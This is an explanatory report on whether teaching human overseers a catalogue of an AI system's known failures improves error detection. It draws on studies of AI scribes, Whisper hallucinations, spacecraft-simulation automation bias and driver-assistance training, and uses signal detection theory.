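# Training human supervisors on an AI system's known failures

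## What a failure catalogue is and how to tell whether teaching it works

An overseer is a person who checks the output of an AI or other automated system and corrects or stops the system when it errs. For example, a doctor reads a note drafted by software before signing it, and a subtitler corrects a machine transcript before publishing it. A failure catalogue is a list of the documented ways in which one particular system fails. An employer or developer can teach it to overseers before they start work. Overseers who know the list may catch more errors, or they may catch more of the errors on it and fewer of the others.

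European law seems to assume that teaching supervisors about a system's limits helps them. The EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must also state known circumstances that may affect the system's accuracy, which is close to requiring a failure catalogue. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the rest, according to the timetable at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 14 does not require any check on whether overseers who understand a system's limits catch more of its errors.

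### The overseer's task

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. They had AI models propose errors and other model runs try to refute them, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error that was not refuted. Two of the three products recorded a physical examination after telephone consultations, which cannot include one. In one of these calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still included a section describing the rash.

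This is a fairly easy case because the clinician was present and knows what happened, but the error is still in a fluent document that is mostly right. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count error detection among the aims of human oversight. They say its success depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A catalogue can improve only the overseer's ability to identify errors.

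Professional expertise alone does not supply that ability. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The participants learned what data the system had trained on and that it had reached 96% accuracy in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy over four blocks, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The participants' accuracy fell too, from 81% to 58%. Half of them judged each sound before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first judgements did not decline significantly. After the experiment, 12.5% of participants reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did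 when asked directly about changes.

### The parts of a catalogue entry

A usable entry describes the behaviour, the conditions that trigger it, the visible sign, how often it happens, and what the overseer should do about it. The table shows these parts for the scribes' invented examinations and for a well-documented failure of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured how often Whisper produces text when nobody is speaking.

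| Part of the entry | AI scribe | Whisper (large-v3 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Records a physical examination that nobody performed | Writes sentences over audio without speech |
| Conditions | Telephone consultation | Silence, music, background noise |
| Visible sign | An examination section in the note of a phone call | Stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" |
| Frequency | Fox and colleagues found it in two of three products | Words on 61.9% of silent clips and 97.0% of music clips |
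| Action | Strike out the section | Replay the audio and delete the words if nobody speaks |

The sign of a failure is the part of a catalogue entry that an overseer uses most, but it seldom appears only in failures. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech and got invented text from 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the invented outputs. But people also say "thank you" in real speech, and Barański and colleagues left such common expressions off their list for automatic deletion because treating every instance as an error could produce many false positives. An overseer who learns "thank you" as a sign of failure could likewise flag correct transcriptions.

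Some failures leave no sign in the output. Fox and colleagues describe a treatment that the clinician proposed and then explicitly retracted, which two products recorded as care delivered. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI summaries of patient records, also concludes that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. For these failures, a catalogue entry can only direct the overseer back to the source.

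A catalogue may be equally vague about when failures occur. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 38% of the 141 who used AI scribes reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% reported more with complex medical histories. These results are a reason to read notes from such consultations slowly, but they don't show which errors to look for.

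How often a model fails depends on the material. Zolkepli checked several audio collections and found failures in 54.70% of clips from a collection of unedited YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from one that its makers had cut to contain speech. The measured rate also depends on the standard used to judge failures. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard that their AI reviewers applied, the share of sampled notes with a confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97%. A catalogue therefore needs to state how each percentage was measured. It also needs to give the model's version number, because retraining can change the rate. Zolkepli retrained Whisper and reduced the share of silent clips for which it produced words from 61.9% to 2.4%, so an overseer of the retrained model who had learned the old entry would be watching for a failure that now rarely happens.

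If an entry is precise enough for a program to apply, a program should probably handle it. Barański and colleagues wrote a program that deletes repeated text and stock phrases from transcripts. On speech padded with noise, it cut the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1% (the rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors). The entries left for people will tend to have vaguer signs and require more judgement.

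### Two predictions about trained overseers

The argument for teaching a catalogue is that it helps supervisors find listed failures, meaning errors of a kind the catalogue describes, more quickly. A clinician who knows that an AI scribe invents examinations after phone calls will check that part of the note first and need less evidence to delete it, which may leave more time for the rest of the note.

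The opposing prediction is that training narrows overseers' attention. Checking is tedious, and a list gives them a place to stop. Once they found no errors in a note's examination section, they would feel that they had checked the whole note. Unlisted failures, errors of a kind the catalogue does not describe, would then get less scrutiny than an untrained person would give them. Overseers may even feel reassured if they think the list is complete.

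Teaching may change very little. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with such aids, concluded that this bias occurs in experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is a strong claim about training in general, while lessons on one system's specific failures are a narrower kind of training.

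The same review divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. A radiologist makes an omission error by missing a bleed because the tool didn't mark it, and a commission error by accepting the tool's mark on a harmless shadow as a bleed. The distinction matters for teaching because an entry on bleeds that the tool misses directs the radiologist to search unmarked parts of the scan, while an entry on false marks directs them to look again at the places the tool marked.

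Overreliance covers both and means accepting the system's output when it is wrong and could have been checked. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from attitudes such as trust. If trained overseers report on a questionnaire that they trust the system less, that is therefore not evidence that they catch more errors. In the heart-sound experiment, average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 while the system went from mostly right to always wrong.

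### Better detection or more suspicion

If trained overseers flag more errors than untrained ones, they may have learned to tell bad output from good, or the training may have made them suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of mathematics that psychologists apply to yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, can distinguish between these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using it for AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use it in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to model tasks in which job candidates check an AI assistant's work.

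The theory needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer calls wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer calls wrong. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person tells the two apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 0.99 and z(0.31) ≈ −0.50. The criterion, c, measures how readily the person calls something an error:

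c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower c means the supervisor objects more readily. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total before calculating the rates.

An overseer who catches 69% of errors and wrongly rejects 31% of correct outputs has a d′ of about 0.99 and a c of 0. Suppose that after a stern talk about the dangers of AI, the same person catches 84% of errors but rejects 50% of correct outputs. Their d′ is still 0.99, but c has dropped to −0.50, so they reject more outputs without being any better at recognising errors. If 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, they now catch 15 more errors and reject 171 more correct outputs. If they had learned to recognise errors better, they might instead catch 84% of them while still rejecting only 31% of correct outputs, for a d′ of about 1.49.

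Shifts this large have been observed, at least in machines. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models oversee another assistant's recommendations and varied how detailed an account the assistant gave of its own checking. The models caught nearly every planted error in all conditions. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. Human overseers may react differently, but the same method can be used to measure their reactions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) likewise argues that, in studies of people, scores for accuracy and for agreement with the AI do not reveal whether the threshold for accepting evidence has moved.

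The term "sensitivity" can be misleading because in radiology it means the share of diseased cases that the reader finds. This is a hit rate, so it can rise just because the reader suspects disease more often.

### Coverage and error ratio

Whether a catalogue is worth teaching depends partly on the system's errors, before any overseer enters the picture. Two quantities, which Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, defined for this purpose, describe an entry:

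coverage = (wrong outputs that the entry describes) ÷ (all wrong outputs)

error ratio = (wrong outputs that the entry describes) ÷ (correct outputs that the entry describes)

Imagine 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. An entry describes 90 of the outputs, 30 of them wrong and 60 correct. Its coverage is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3 and its error ratio is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. An error ratio of 0.5 means that one case in three is wrong, since there is one wrong output for every two correct ones. (In general a ratio of r corresponds to an error rate of r ÷ (1 + r).)

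Entries with high coverage tend to have low error ratios, and vice versa. The entry "this system makes mistakes" has a coverage of 1, because it describes every error, but its error ratio is only 100 ÷ 900, or 0.11. It is a general warning, which overseers can't act on because it doesn't specify how or where the system errs. An entry that fits five outputs, four of them wrong, has a high error ratio of 4 but a coverage of only 0.04. A low error ratio is not always a reason to drop an entry. Where an error could kill someone, a failure that occurs in one case out of 20 may be worth including.

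Coverage can also describe a whole catalogue, as the share of all errors that fall under at least one entry. This share is hard to measure outside a test set because some errors haven't been noticed yet. Those errors are unlikely to be in the catalogue, so an estimate based only on reported errors will probably be too high.

### The balance between gain and loss

Coverage determines how much a loss on unlisted failures matters. Let q be the coverage of the whole catalogue. Then

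change in detection = q × (change on listed failures) + (1 − q) × (change on unlisted failures)

The formula and the examples that follow are illustrations devised for this report, and the gains and losses in the examples are invented. The formula is only a weighted average, but it shows why the same lesson can help in one setting and do harm in another.

Suppose 60% of failures are listed (q = 0.6), and training raises the detection of listed failures by 20 percentage points but lowers the detection of unlisted ones by 10. Overall detection then changes by 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 12 − 4 = +8 points, so the training helps even though it has narrowed supervisors' attention a good deal.

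Stringham and colleagues found a coverage of 0.112 for the only group of school mathematics problems on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reached an error ratio of 0.5. With q = 0.112, the same gain of 20 points and a smaller loss of 3, the result is 0.112 × 20 − 0.888 × 3 = 2.24 − 2.66, or about −0.4 points, so a slight loss of attention to everything else cancels a large gain on the listed failure.

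The break-even loss is the gain multiplied by q ÷ (1 − q). For a gain of 20 points, it is 30 points when q is 0.6 and 2.5 points when q is 0.112.

Coverage (q) tends to fall when developers fix their systems, because they mostly fix the errors they have documented. Suppose 60 of a system's 100 errors are on the list and an update removes 54 of those. Only 6 of the remaining 46 errors are listed, so q has dropped from 0.6 to 0.13. If the overseers keep the habits that gave a net gain of 8 points before the update, the same gain of 20 points on listed errors and loss of 10 on unlisted ones now give a net loss of about 6.

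The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which a user can fix by weighting each error by the harm it would do. It also ignores false alarms, so it doesn't distinguish better supervisors from more suspicious ones. Measuring false alarms requires a test that includes correct output.

### A test that would settle the matter

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments close to the right kind, in which people validated information that an AI system had extracted. One varied what participants learned before the task. In an analysis based on signal detection theory, this prior information had a significant effect on how well people detected errors.

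To test a catalogue, researchers would randomly assign overseers to study the catalogue, receive a general warning of the same length, or get no training. All three groups would then check the same mixture of listed failures, unlisted failures and correct output. The warning group is needed because any training session may make people more wary. If the catalogue group does no better than the warning group, the contents of the list added nothing. Each possible effect of the catalogue would produce a different pattern of results relative to the group with no training.

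| Effect of the catalogue | Listed failures caught | Unlisted failures caught | Correct output rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of listed failures only | More | Same | Same |
| Narrowed attention | More | Fewer | Same or fewer |
| General suspicion | More | More | More |
| Skill that carries over to other failures | More | More | Same |

A study that tests only listed failures gets "more" in every row and cannot choose among them.

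A fair comparison depends on several details of the design. Listed failures may be easier to spot than unlisted ones, so researchers can write two catalogues and teach each to half of the catalogue group. Every failure is then listed for some participants and unlisted for others. The correct outputs should include some that resemble listed failures, such as the transcript of a recording in which somebody really says "thank you", because participants who rely on a learned sign can mistake these for errors. Errors should also be about as rare as they are at work, because people search differently when every second item contains an error than when one in fifty does.

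The hardest requirement to meet is sample size. Suppose untrained overseers catch 60% of errors. At the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 80 judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80% on listed failures. To detect a drop from 60% to 57% on unlisted failures, it needs about 4,200 per group, and more if each person contributes many judgements. Forty people who each judge 20 unlisted failures supply only 800 judgements. A study of that size would clearly show the 20-point gain but would probably miss the 3-point loss, which outweighs the gain if the catalogue covers 11.2% of failures.

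## Operators of automated process control: failures told and failures experienced

Psychologists were studying how people supervise automated machinery long before language models existed. In a series of experiments in Berlin, some participants were only told that an automated aid could fail, while others also saw it fail in a particular way before the main test. One of these experiments tested both groups on that failure and on a different one. The participants did not study a catalogue of failures, but a test of such a catalogue would need a similar comparison.

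### A simulated spacecraft and its diagnostic aid

The Berlin researchers used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems normally run by themselves and control cabin conditions such as oxygen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure. Occasionally a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor breaks. An automated aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the steps for dealing with the fault. If the diagnosis is right, the repair the operator orders takes effect after 60 seconds.

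The operator can check AFIRA's work against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last four minutes. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears again after 10 seconds. The clicks are logged, so the researchers know what people looked at without asking them. Checking takes effort because the operator also has to write down a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appears at unpredictable times.

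AFIRA can miss a fault and raise no alarm. An operator who relies on the alarm then overlooks the fault, which is an omission error. AFIRA can also raise the alarm but give a false diagnosis, and an operator who then orders the wrong repair makes a commission error. The operator has to check the readings while everything seems fine to catch a missed fault, and between the alarm and the repair order to catch a false diagnosis.

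### Two missed alarms in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for ignoring the procedure. In the first session, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to work with a diagnostic aid called AFIRA, and the experimenters told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. AFIRA then handled all ten training faults correctly for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the rest. To make sure the second group noticed the misses, the experimenters had them record every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

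The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Result in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on readings per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the fault at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the fault at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
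| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training checked the readings about a third more often while nothing seemed wrong than students who had only been warned about them, and far fewer of them overlooked the first unannounced fault. By the second fault, this advantage had almost disappeared. The experienced group did equally well both times, so the second fault was probably not much easier to spot. More likely, the warned-only students learned from a single missed alarm during the test what the others had already learned in training.

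The percentages come from very few people. In the experienced group, 18.2% is 2 of 11 students. The warned-only group should have had 12, but 80% fits 8 of 10 and 22.2% fits 2 of 9, so the counts seem to leave some students out. The missing students probably do not explain the result. Even if two uncounted students had noticed the first fault, 8 of 12 warned-only students would have overlooked it, compared with 2 of 11 experienced students.

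It is less clear how the training worked. Bahner and colleagues found that students who noticed the first missed alarm had not looked at the readings significantly more often during the first nine faults than students who overlooked it. Perhaps the trained students also knew better what an unannounced fault looks like, or perhaps the sample was too small to show the connection.

The warning did little good by itself, since most of the students who had only heard it overlooked the first fault. There was no group without a warning, so we don't know whether it helped at all. The warning was also general, and did not mention that AFIRA sometimes fails to raise an alarm or which faults it tends to miss, as a catalogue would. The experiment therefore compares a vague statement with a specific experience. A specific statement might work better than the vague one, but it could still work less well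 than the experience, since the students who experienced the failure also got feedback on whether they had caught it.

### Protection against one kind of failure

The missed alarms in training apparently changed how the students thought of AFIRA's alarm but did not make them suspicious of AFIRA in general. They did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly, and they followed the false diagnosis about as often as the warned-only group.

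An experiment that Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported in 2006 suggests that training can change how people check diagnoses. According to Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen the aid give false diagnoses during training later cross-checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures might occur. But they did not look at the readings more often while no alarm was on. So training can change both habits, and in each experiment it changed only the one that the training failure had shown to be necessary. The 2006 finding about monitoring came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers did not think could support a firm conclusion. The 2008 experiment, with the failures reversed, makes it more credible.

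A longer 2008 paper also dealt with training on false diagnoses. According to the summary of its results in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 21% of participants followed a false diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail tended more to accept diagnoses without enough checking.

Bahner and colleagues point out that their results contradict earlier research suggesting that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. They consider it desirable that distrust doesn't spread, because operators who can tell reliable functions from unreliable ones don't waste effort on the reliable ones. But this also leaves operators unprepared for a failure that has not happened yet. The researchers advise including every automated function, and the ways it can fail, in the training.

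That is feasible for an aid with two functions. A language model that drafts documents can fail in many more ways, so it matters a lot whether experiencing one kind of failure protects against others. A clinician who has seen an AI scribe invent a physical examination might or might not become more alert to invented test results. The AutoCAMS experiments cannot settle this, because they compare only two broad kinds of failure. Bahner and colleagues do not say whether AFIRA missed the same faults in training and in the test.

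### No transfer is not the same as a loss

For the students trained on missed alarms, a false diagnosis was a failure their training had not covered. They did no better or worse on it than the warned-only group, so they did not show the loss that the argument against catalogues predicts. If that holds generally, training can only help, however few failures it covers.

The experiment was much too small to rule out a loss, though. The groups had only 11 and 12 students, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share who followed the false diagnosis extends about 35 percentage points in either direction. Training cut the share who overlooked the first unannounced fault by 62 points. A 35-point loss on false diagnoses would cancel that gain if missed alarms made up about 36% of the aid's failures, and would outweigh it if they made up less.

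AutoCAMS may also be a setting where a loss is unlikely, because the operator watches for missed alarms during quiet periods and checks diagnoses after an alarm, so the two activities do not compete for time. A clinician correcting a note has one stretch of time for the whole document, so extra time spent on the examination section may leave less for the rest. Even in AutoCAMS, the additional clicks could have hurt the students' performance on the two side tasks, which Bahner and colleagues do not report.

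### The second time an aid fails

Operators can also learn from a failure that happens after training. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment with 88 engineering students, which the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues presents again. All the students had practised with an aid that was always right, but had been told that it was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis after training was wrong. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

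Of the 44 students for whom this was the first failure, 9 (about 20%) followed the false diagnosis. Of the 44 who had already seen a failure, 2 (4.5%) did. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more student in the experienced group had made the mistake.

The protection may have weakened with time. When the false diagnosis came after only 5 correct ones, 6 of the 22 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed it, and none of the 22 who had. When it came after 20 correct ones, 3 students without that experience and 2 with it followed it. Groups of 22 are too small to show whether this is a real decline, and the log of what students checked is evidence against one. Over four half-hour blocks, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others.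 The gap did not shrink significantly over that time, and the students who checked more did not take significantly longer.

The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their more careful checking continued. Someone who had only asked about trust would have concluded that the lesson had worn off.

This experiment provides evidence only about listed failures, because the aid failed in the same way both times. Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the early failure could have made students better at recognising false diagnoses or only more willing to reject any diagnosis. Their fuller checking suggests, however, that they were at least looking at the evidence.

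### Looking at the evidence and missing it

More checking does not always catch more errors. In the first of two experiments in their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid, while another 14 worked without one. The experimenters explicitly warned the aided students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses the aid gave a false one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

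Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who noticed the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. They seem to have opened the readings without really checking them against the diagnosis.

To find out whether this was so, the researchers stopped the simulation in the 88-student experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the false diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and he could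 not clearly explain why. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, 4 failed to recall all the necessary readings.

A catalogue entry that only lists where to look would not have helped the students who looked and failed to notice. An entry that described the abnormal reading might have helped them, as might having to write down each value before going on. The Berlin experiments tested neither idea, but they do show why a study of training should count the errors people catch, since the number of checks they perform can overstate how well they do.

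The logs from the first experiment also show that the students kept opening over 90% of the readings strictly necessary to verify a diagnosis, while opening fewer of the useful but inessential ones as the session went on. Manzey and colleagues consider this efficient, since it saved effort without harming the diagnoses. It worked because the students knew which readings mattered for each fault. An overseer who faces an unlisted failure doesn't know which readings matter, and the useful but inessential ones may be those that reveal the failure.

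Students checked diagnoses less thoroughly when the checks were more difficult. When a diagnosis took two readings to verify, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings. When they also had to adjust the system and watch its response, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. The students whose aid did the most work for them were the most likely to skip these adjustments. An entry that recommends a laborious action may therefore have less effect than one that recommends a quick look.

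### Telling operators when and why an aid errs

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, studied training about a specific known weakness in an automated tool. Air traffic controllers in a simulation used the tool to look for conflicts between aircraft. It was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. One group of controllers learned about this weakness before the experiment.

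The trained controllers trusted the tool less in those situations, as intended, but their overall performance was no better. They were more likely to report conflicts, including ones that did not exist, which in signal detection theory is a lower criterion. The lesson was short and described only when the tool would err, so it may have made the controllers warier without showing them how to recognise an error.

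The trained controllers also reported being more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question. Masalonis describes this greater acceptance as general and does not say that it was limited to normal traffic. Accepting the judgements was usually right, because the tool was usually right. The finding still fits the concern that overseers who are given a catalogue of failures will worry less about anything it leaves out, though the evidence is thin because it rests on self-reports.

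Dzindolet and colleagues reported similar results in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). Students searched pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. Once they had seen the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

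Perhaps an explanation leads people to expect errors only in cases they understand, whereas without one they think errors could happen anywhere. If so, explaining failures in a catalogue could make overseers less careful, and developers should not assume that more explanation is always safer. The same effect would be an improvement for an aid that people distrust too much. Neither experiment compared explanations with failures experienced in training, so together with the AutoCAMS results they give only an indirect reason to prefer experience.

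### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS experiments support this claim if "prevent" means "eliminate". Even among students who had already seen the aid fail in the same way, 2 of 11 overlooked a missed alarm and 2 of 44 followed a false diagnosis. The claim also holds up fairly well for general warnings, since every student who worked with the aid in these experiments heard such a warning and many still made the error the first time the aid failed.

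But the claim is wrong if it means that training makes no difference. Experiencing a failure reduced errors at the next failure of the same kind by roughly three quarters, for both missed alarms and false diagnoses. Manzey, one of the review's two authors, also worked on these experiments, and in the same year as the review he and his colleagues suggested that experiencing failures directly may be an effective countermeasure. The review also says that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the habit of monitoring automation too little. That fits the AutoCAMS results, where most students who had only been warned about failures were still unprepared for the aid's first missed alarm after hours of practice without faults in the aid.

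Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue that organisations tend to respond to overreliance with training or new procedures, which do not address all of its causes. The students who opened the right readings but did not take them in are a plausible example, because they had the skills, had heard the warning and were following the procedure.

It is hard to judge how far these results apply outside the laboratory. The AutoCAMS experiments used engineering students who worked with the aid for a few hours, whereas real operators get used to a system over months or years. The share of students who followed the false diagnosis also varied widely, even though all three experiments used versions of the same simulation. It was about 74% in the 2008 experiment on missed alarms, 43% in the first experiment of the 2012 paper, and 20% among those without earlier experience in the second. The direction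 of the training effect is therefore more believable than its exact size.

A later experiment tested whether the effects of such training last. Forty-five people trained on a similar simulation with an aid that was fully reliable, gave false diagnoses or missed faults, and were tested a week later. Those whose aid had missed faults were very prone to accept false diagnoses, again as expected if experience of one failure does not protect against another. The training also produced different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

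## Drivers given correct and incomplete lists of a system's limits

In the Berlin experiments, operators had different experiences but all received much the same vague warning. In several driving experiments, researchers instead told groups of drivers different things about what the same automation could not do, or told them nothing, before the drivers supervised it. Most of these experiments tested drivers only on failures that the training had listed, but one also included hazards that the training had left out.

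### Three descriptions of one cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published an experiment on what to tell drivers about these limits beforehand. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, also reports the experiment. Three matched groups of 17 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. The system was the same for everyone, but each group received a different description of it.

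The participants also worked on a visual side task during each drive. Beggiato reasoned that drivers who expected trouble would do less of it, and so used their pace on the task as a measure of awareness.

| Description | Trust and acceptance | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the problems that would occur | Rose steadily | Did less of the side task when a problem was likely |
| Incomplete: an idealised account without the problems | Fell steadily and did not recover | Did less of it only after meeting a problem once |
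| Incorrect: additional problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Became less aware of the invented problems by the second drive |

The drivers with the incomplete description were unprepared for the first problem. They learned from it and were more careful in similar situations on later drives, but their trust kept falling. The same problems did not reduce trust in this way among drivers who had known about them. Omitting a limit therefore seems to leave people unprepared when they first encounter it and to cause a lasting loss of trust. That loss matters less if people stay careful and keep using the system, and these drivers became more aware even as their trust declined.

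The idealised description listed no problems at all, so the experiment compared a full list with an empty one. It could not show whether a partial list makes drivers less alert to the failures it omits, because no group was warned about only some of the problems that occurred.

A description that emphasises a system's strengths can also make drivers overconfident before anything goes wrong. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet describes an AAA Foundation experiment in which 90 people drove the same car. Half heard that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and received training that emphasised its capabilities. The rest heard that it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limits and their own responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident afterwards, and some were overconfident.

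### Warnings that never come true

All three groups in the simulator ended up with similar beliefs about the cruise control. These beliefs still included the problems drivers had encountered, but tended to leave out those they had only read about.

Drivers on real roads also tended to forget limits they hadn't encountered. Beggiato had 15 people read the owner's manual of a car with adaptive cruise control and then drive the same route ten times in two months. Their trust, acceptance and skill levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel. Forgetting was harmless in the simulator, where the invented problems never occurred, but it is dangerous on the road because a failure that does not turn up in ten drives may turn up in the hundredth. Overseers will tend to forget the rare failures first, and these may include the most serious.

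Drivers may seldom notice failures that would remind them of a system's limits. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, questioned 25 people who had used such systems in the weeks after a training video. Only three reported encountering a limit. The systems may rarely have failed, but the drivers may also have missed some failures. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, cite road tests of five systems in which something went wrong about every 8 miles.

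Beggiato recommends periodic reminders, for example on the car's display. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) tried interactive lessons in a moving car, but measured whether drivers engaged with them, not whether the lessons worked.

Researchers disagree about how long the list should be. Beggiato found that warnings about problems that never occurred reduced trust only at first, and concluded "the more information given, the better, in the long run". But his participants had agreed to keep driving with the system. After watching a video about the limits of driver assistance, two of DeGuzman's participants, who had never used it, said they would not use it at all because it had so many limits.

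### Knowing a limit without acting on it

Drivers who remember a limit still have to recognise the situation when it arises. In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested this with 28 people in a simulator that showed videos of a partially automated car driving through a city. One group received specific information about what the system could and could not do, and the other received none. Participants pressed a button whenever they thought they needed to take over. The researchers had already sorted the videos by whether they required a takeover, using the information given to the first group.

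Overall, the information did not appear to help people decide correctly, even though the study tested only listed failures, where a catalogue should help most. However, a study of 28 people could easily miss a moderate benefit.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, reported a more alarming version of the problem from three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in real cars. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their responsibilities.

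Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. Perhaps they expected the car to deal with it because it had driven faultlessly for half an hour. The crashes show that a driver can know the limits, watch the road and still fail to intervene, much like the students in the spacecraft simulation who opened the right readings without taking them in. The crash rate alone does not prove that the instructions were useless, because it does not show how many drivers would have crashed without them.

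### Better test scores and the same decisions

The 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues more clearly distinguish what drivers know from what they do. In the first, 60 drivers watched a video about the limits of adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and a system that combined automatic speed control and steering. A third watched only this video, another third also learned about drivers' weaknesses, such as trusting the system too much, and the rest received corrections to their answers on a knowledge test.

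All three groups knew more afterwards. The group given corrections improved most, from 62% to 91% on the questions about cruise control. The drivers then went through short simulated scenarios, with instructions to switch a system off when it reached a limit and otherwise leave it on. In every group, between 68% and 72% of decisions were correct. The differences between groups were not significant, and accuracy varied much more with the scenario than with the lesson.

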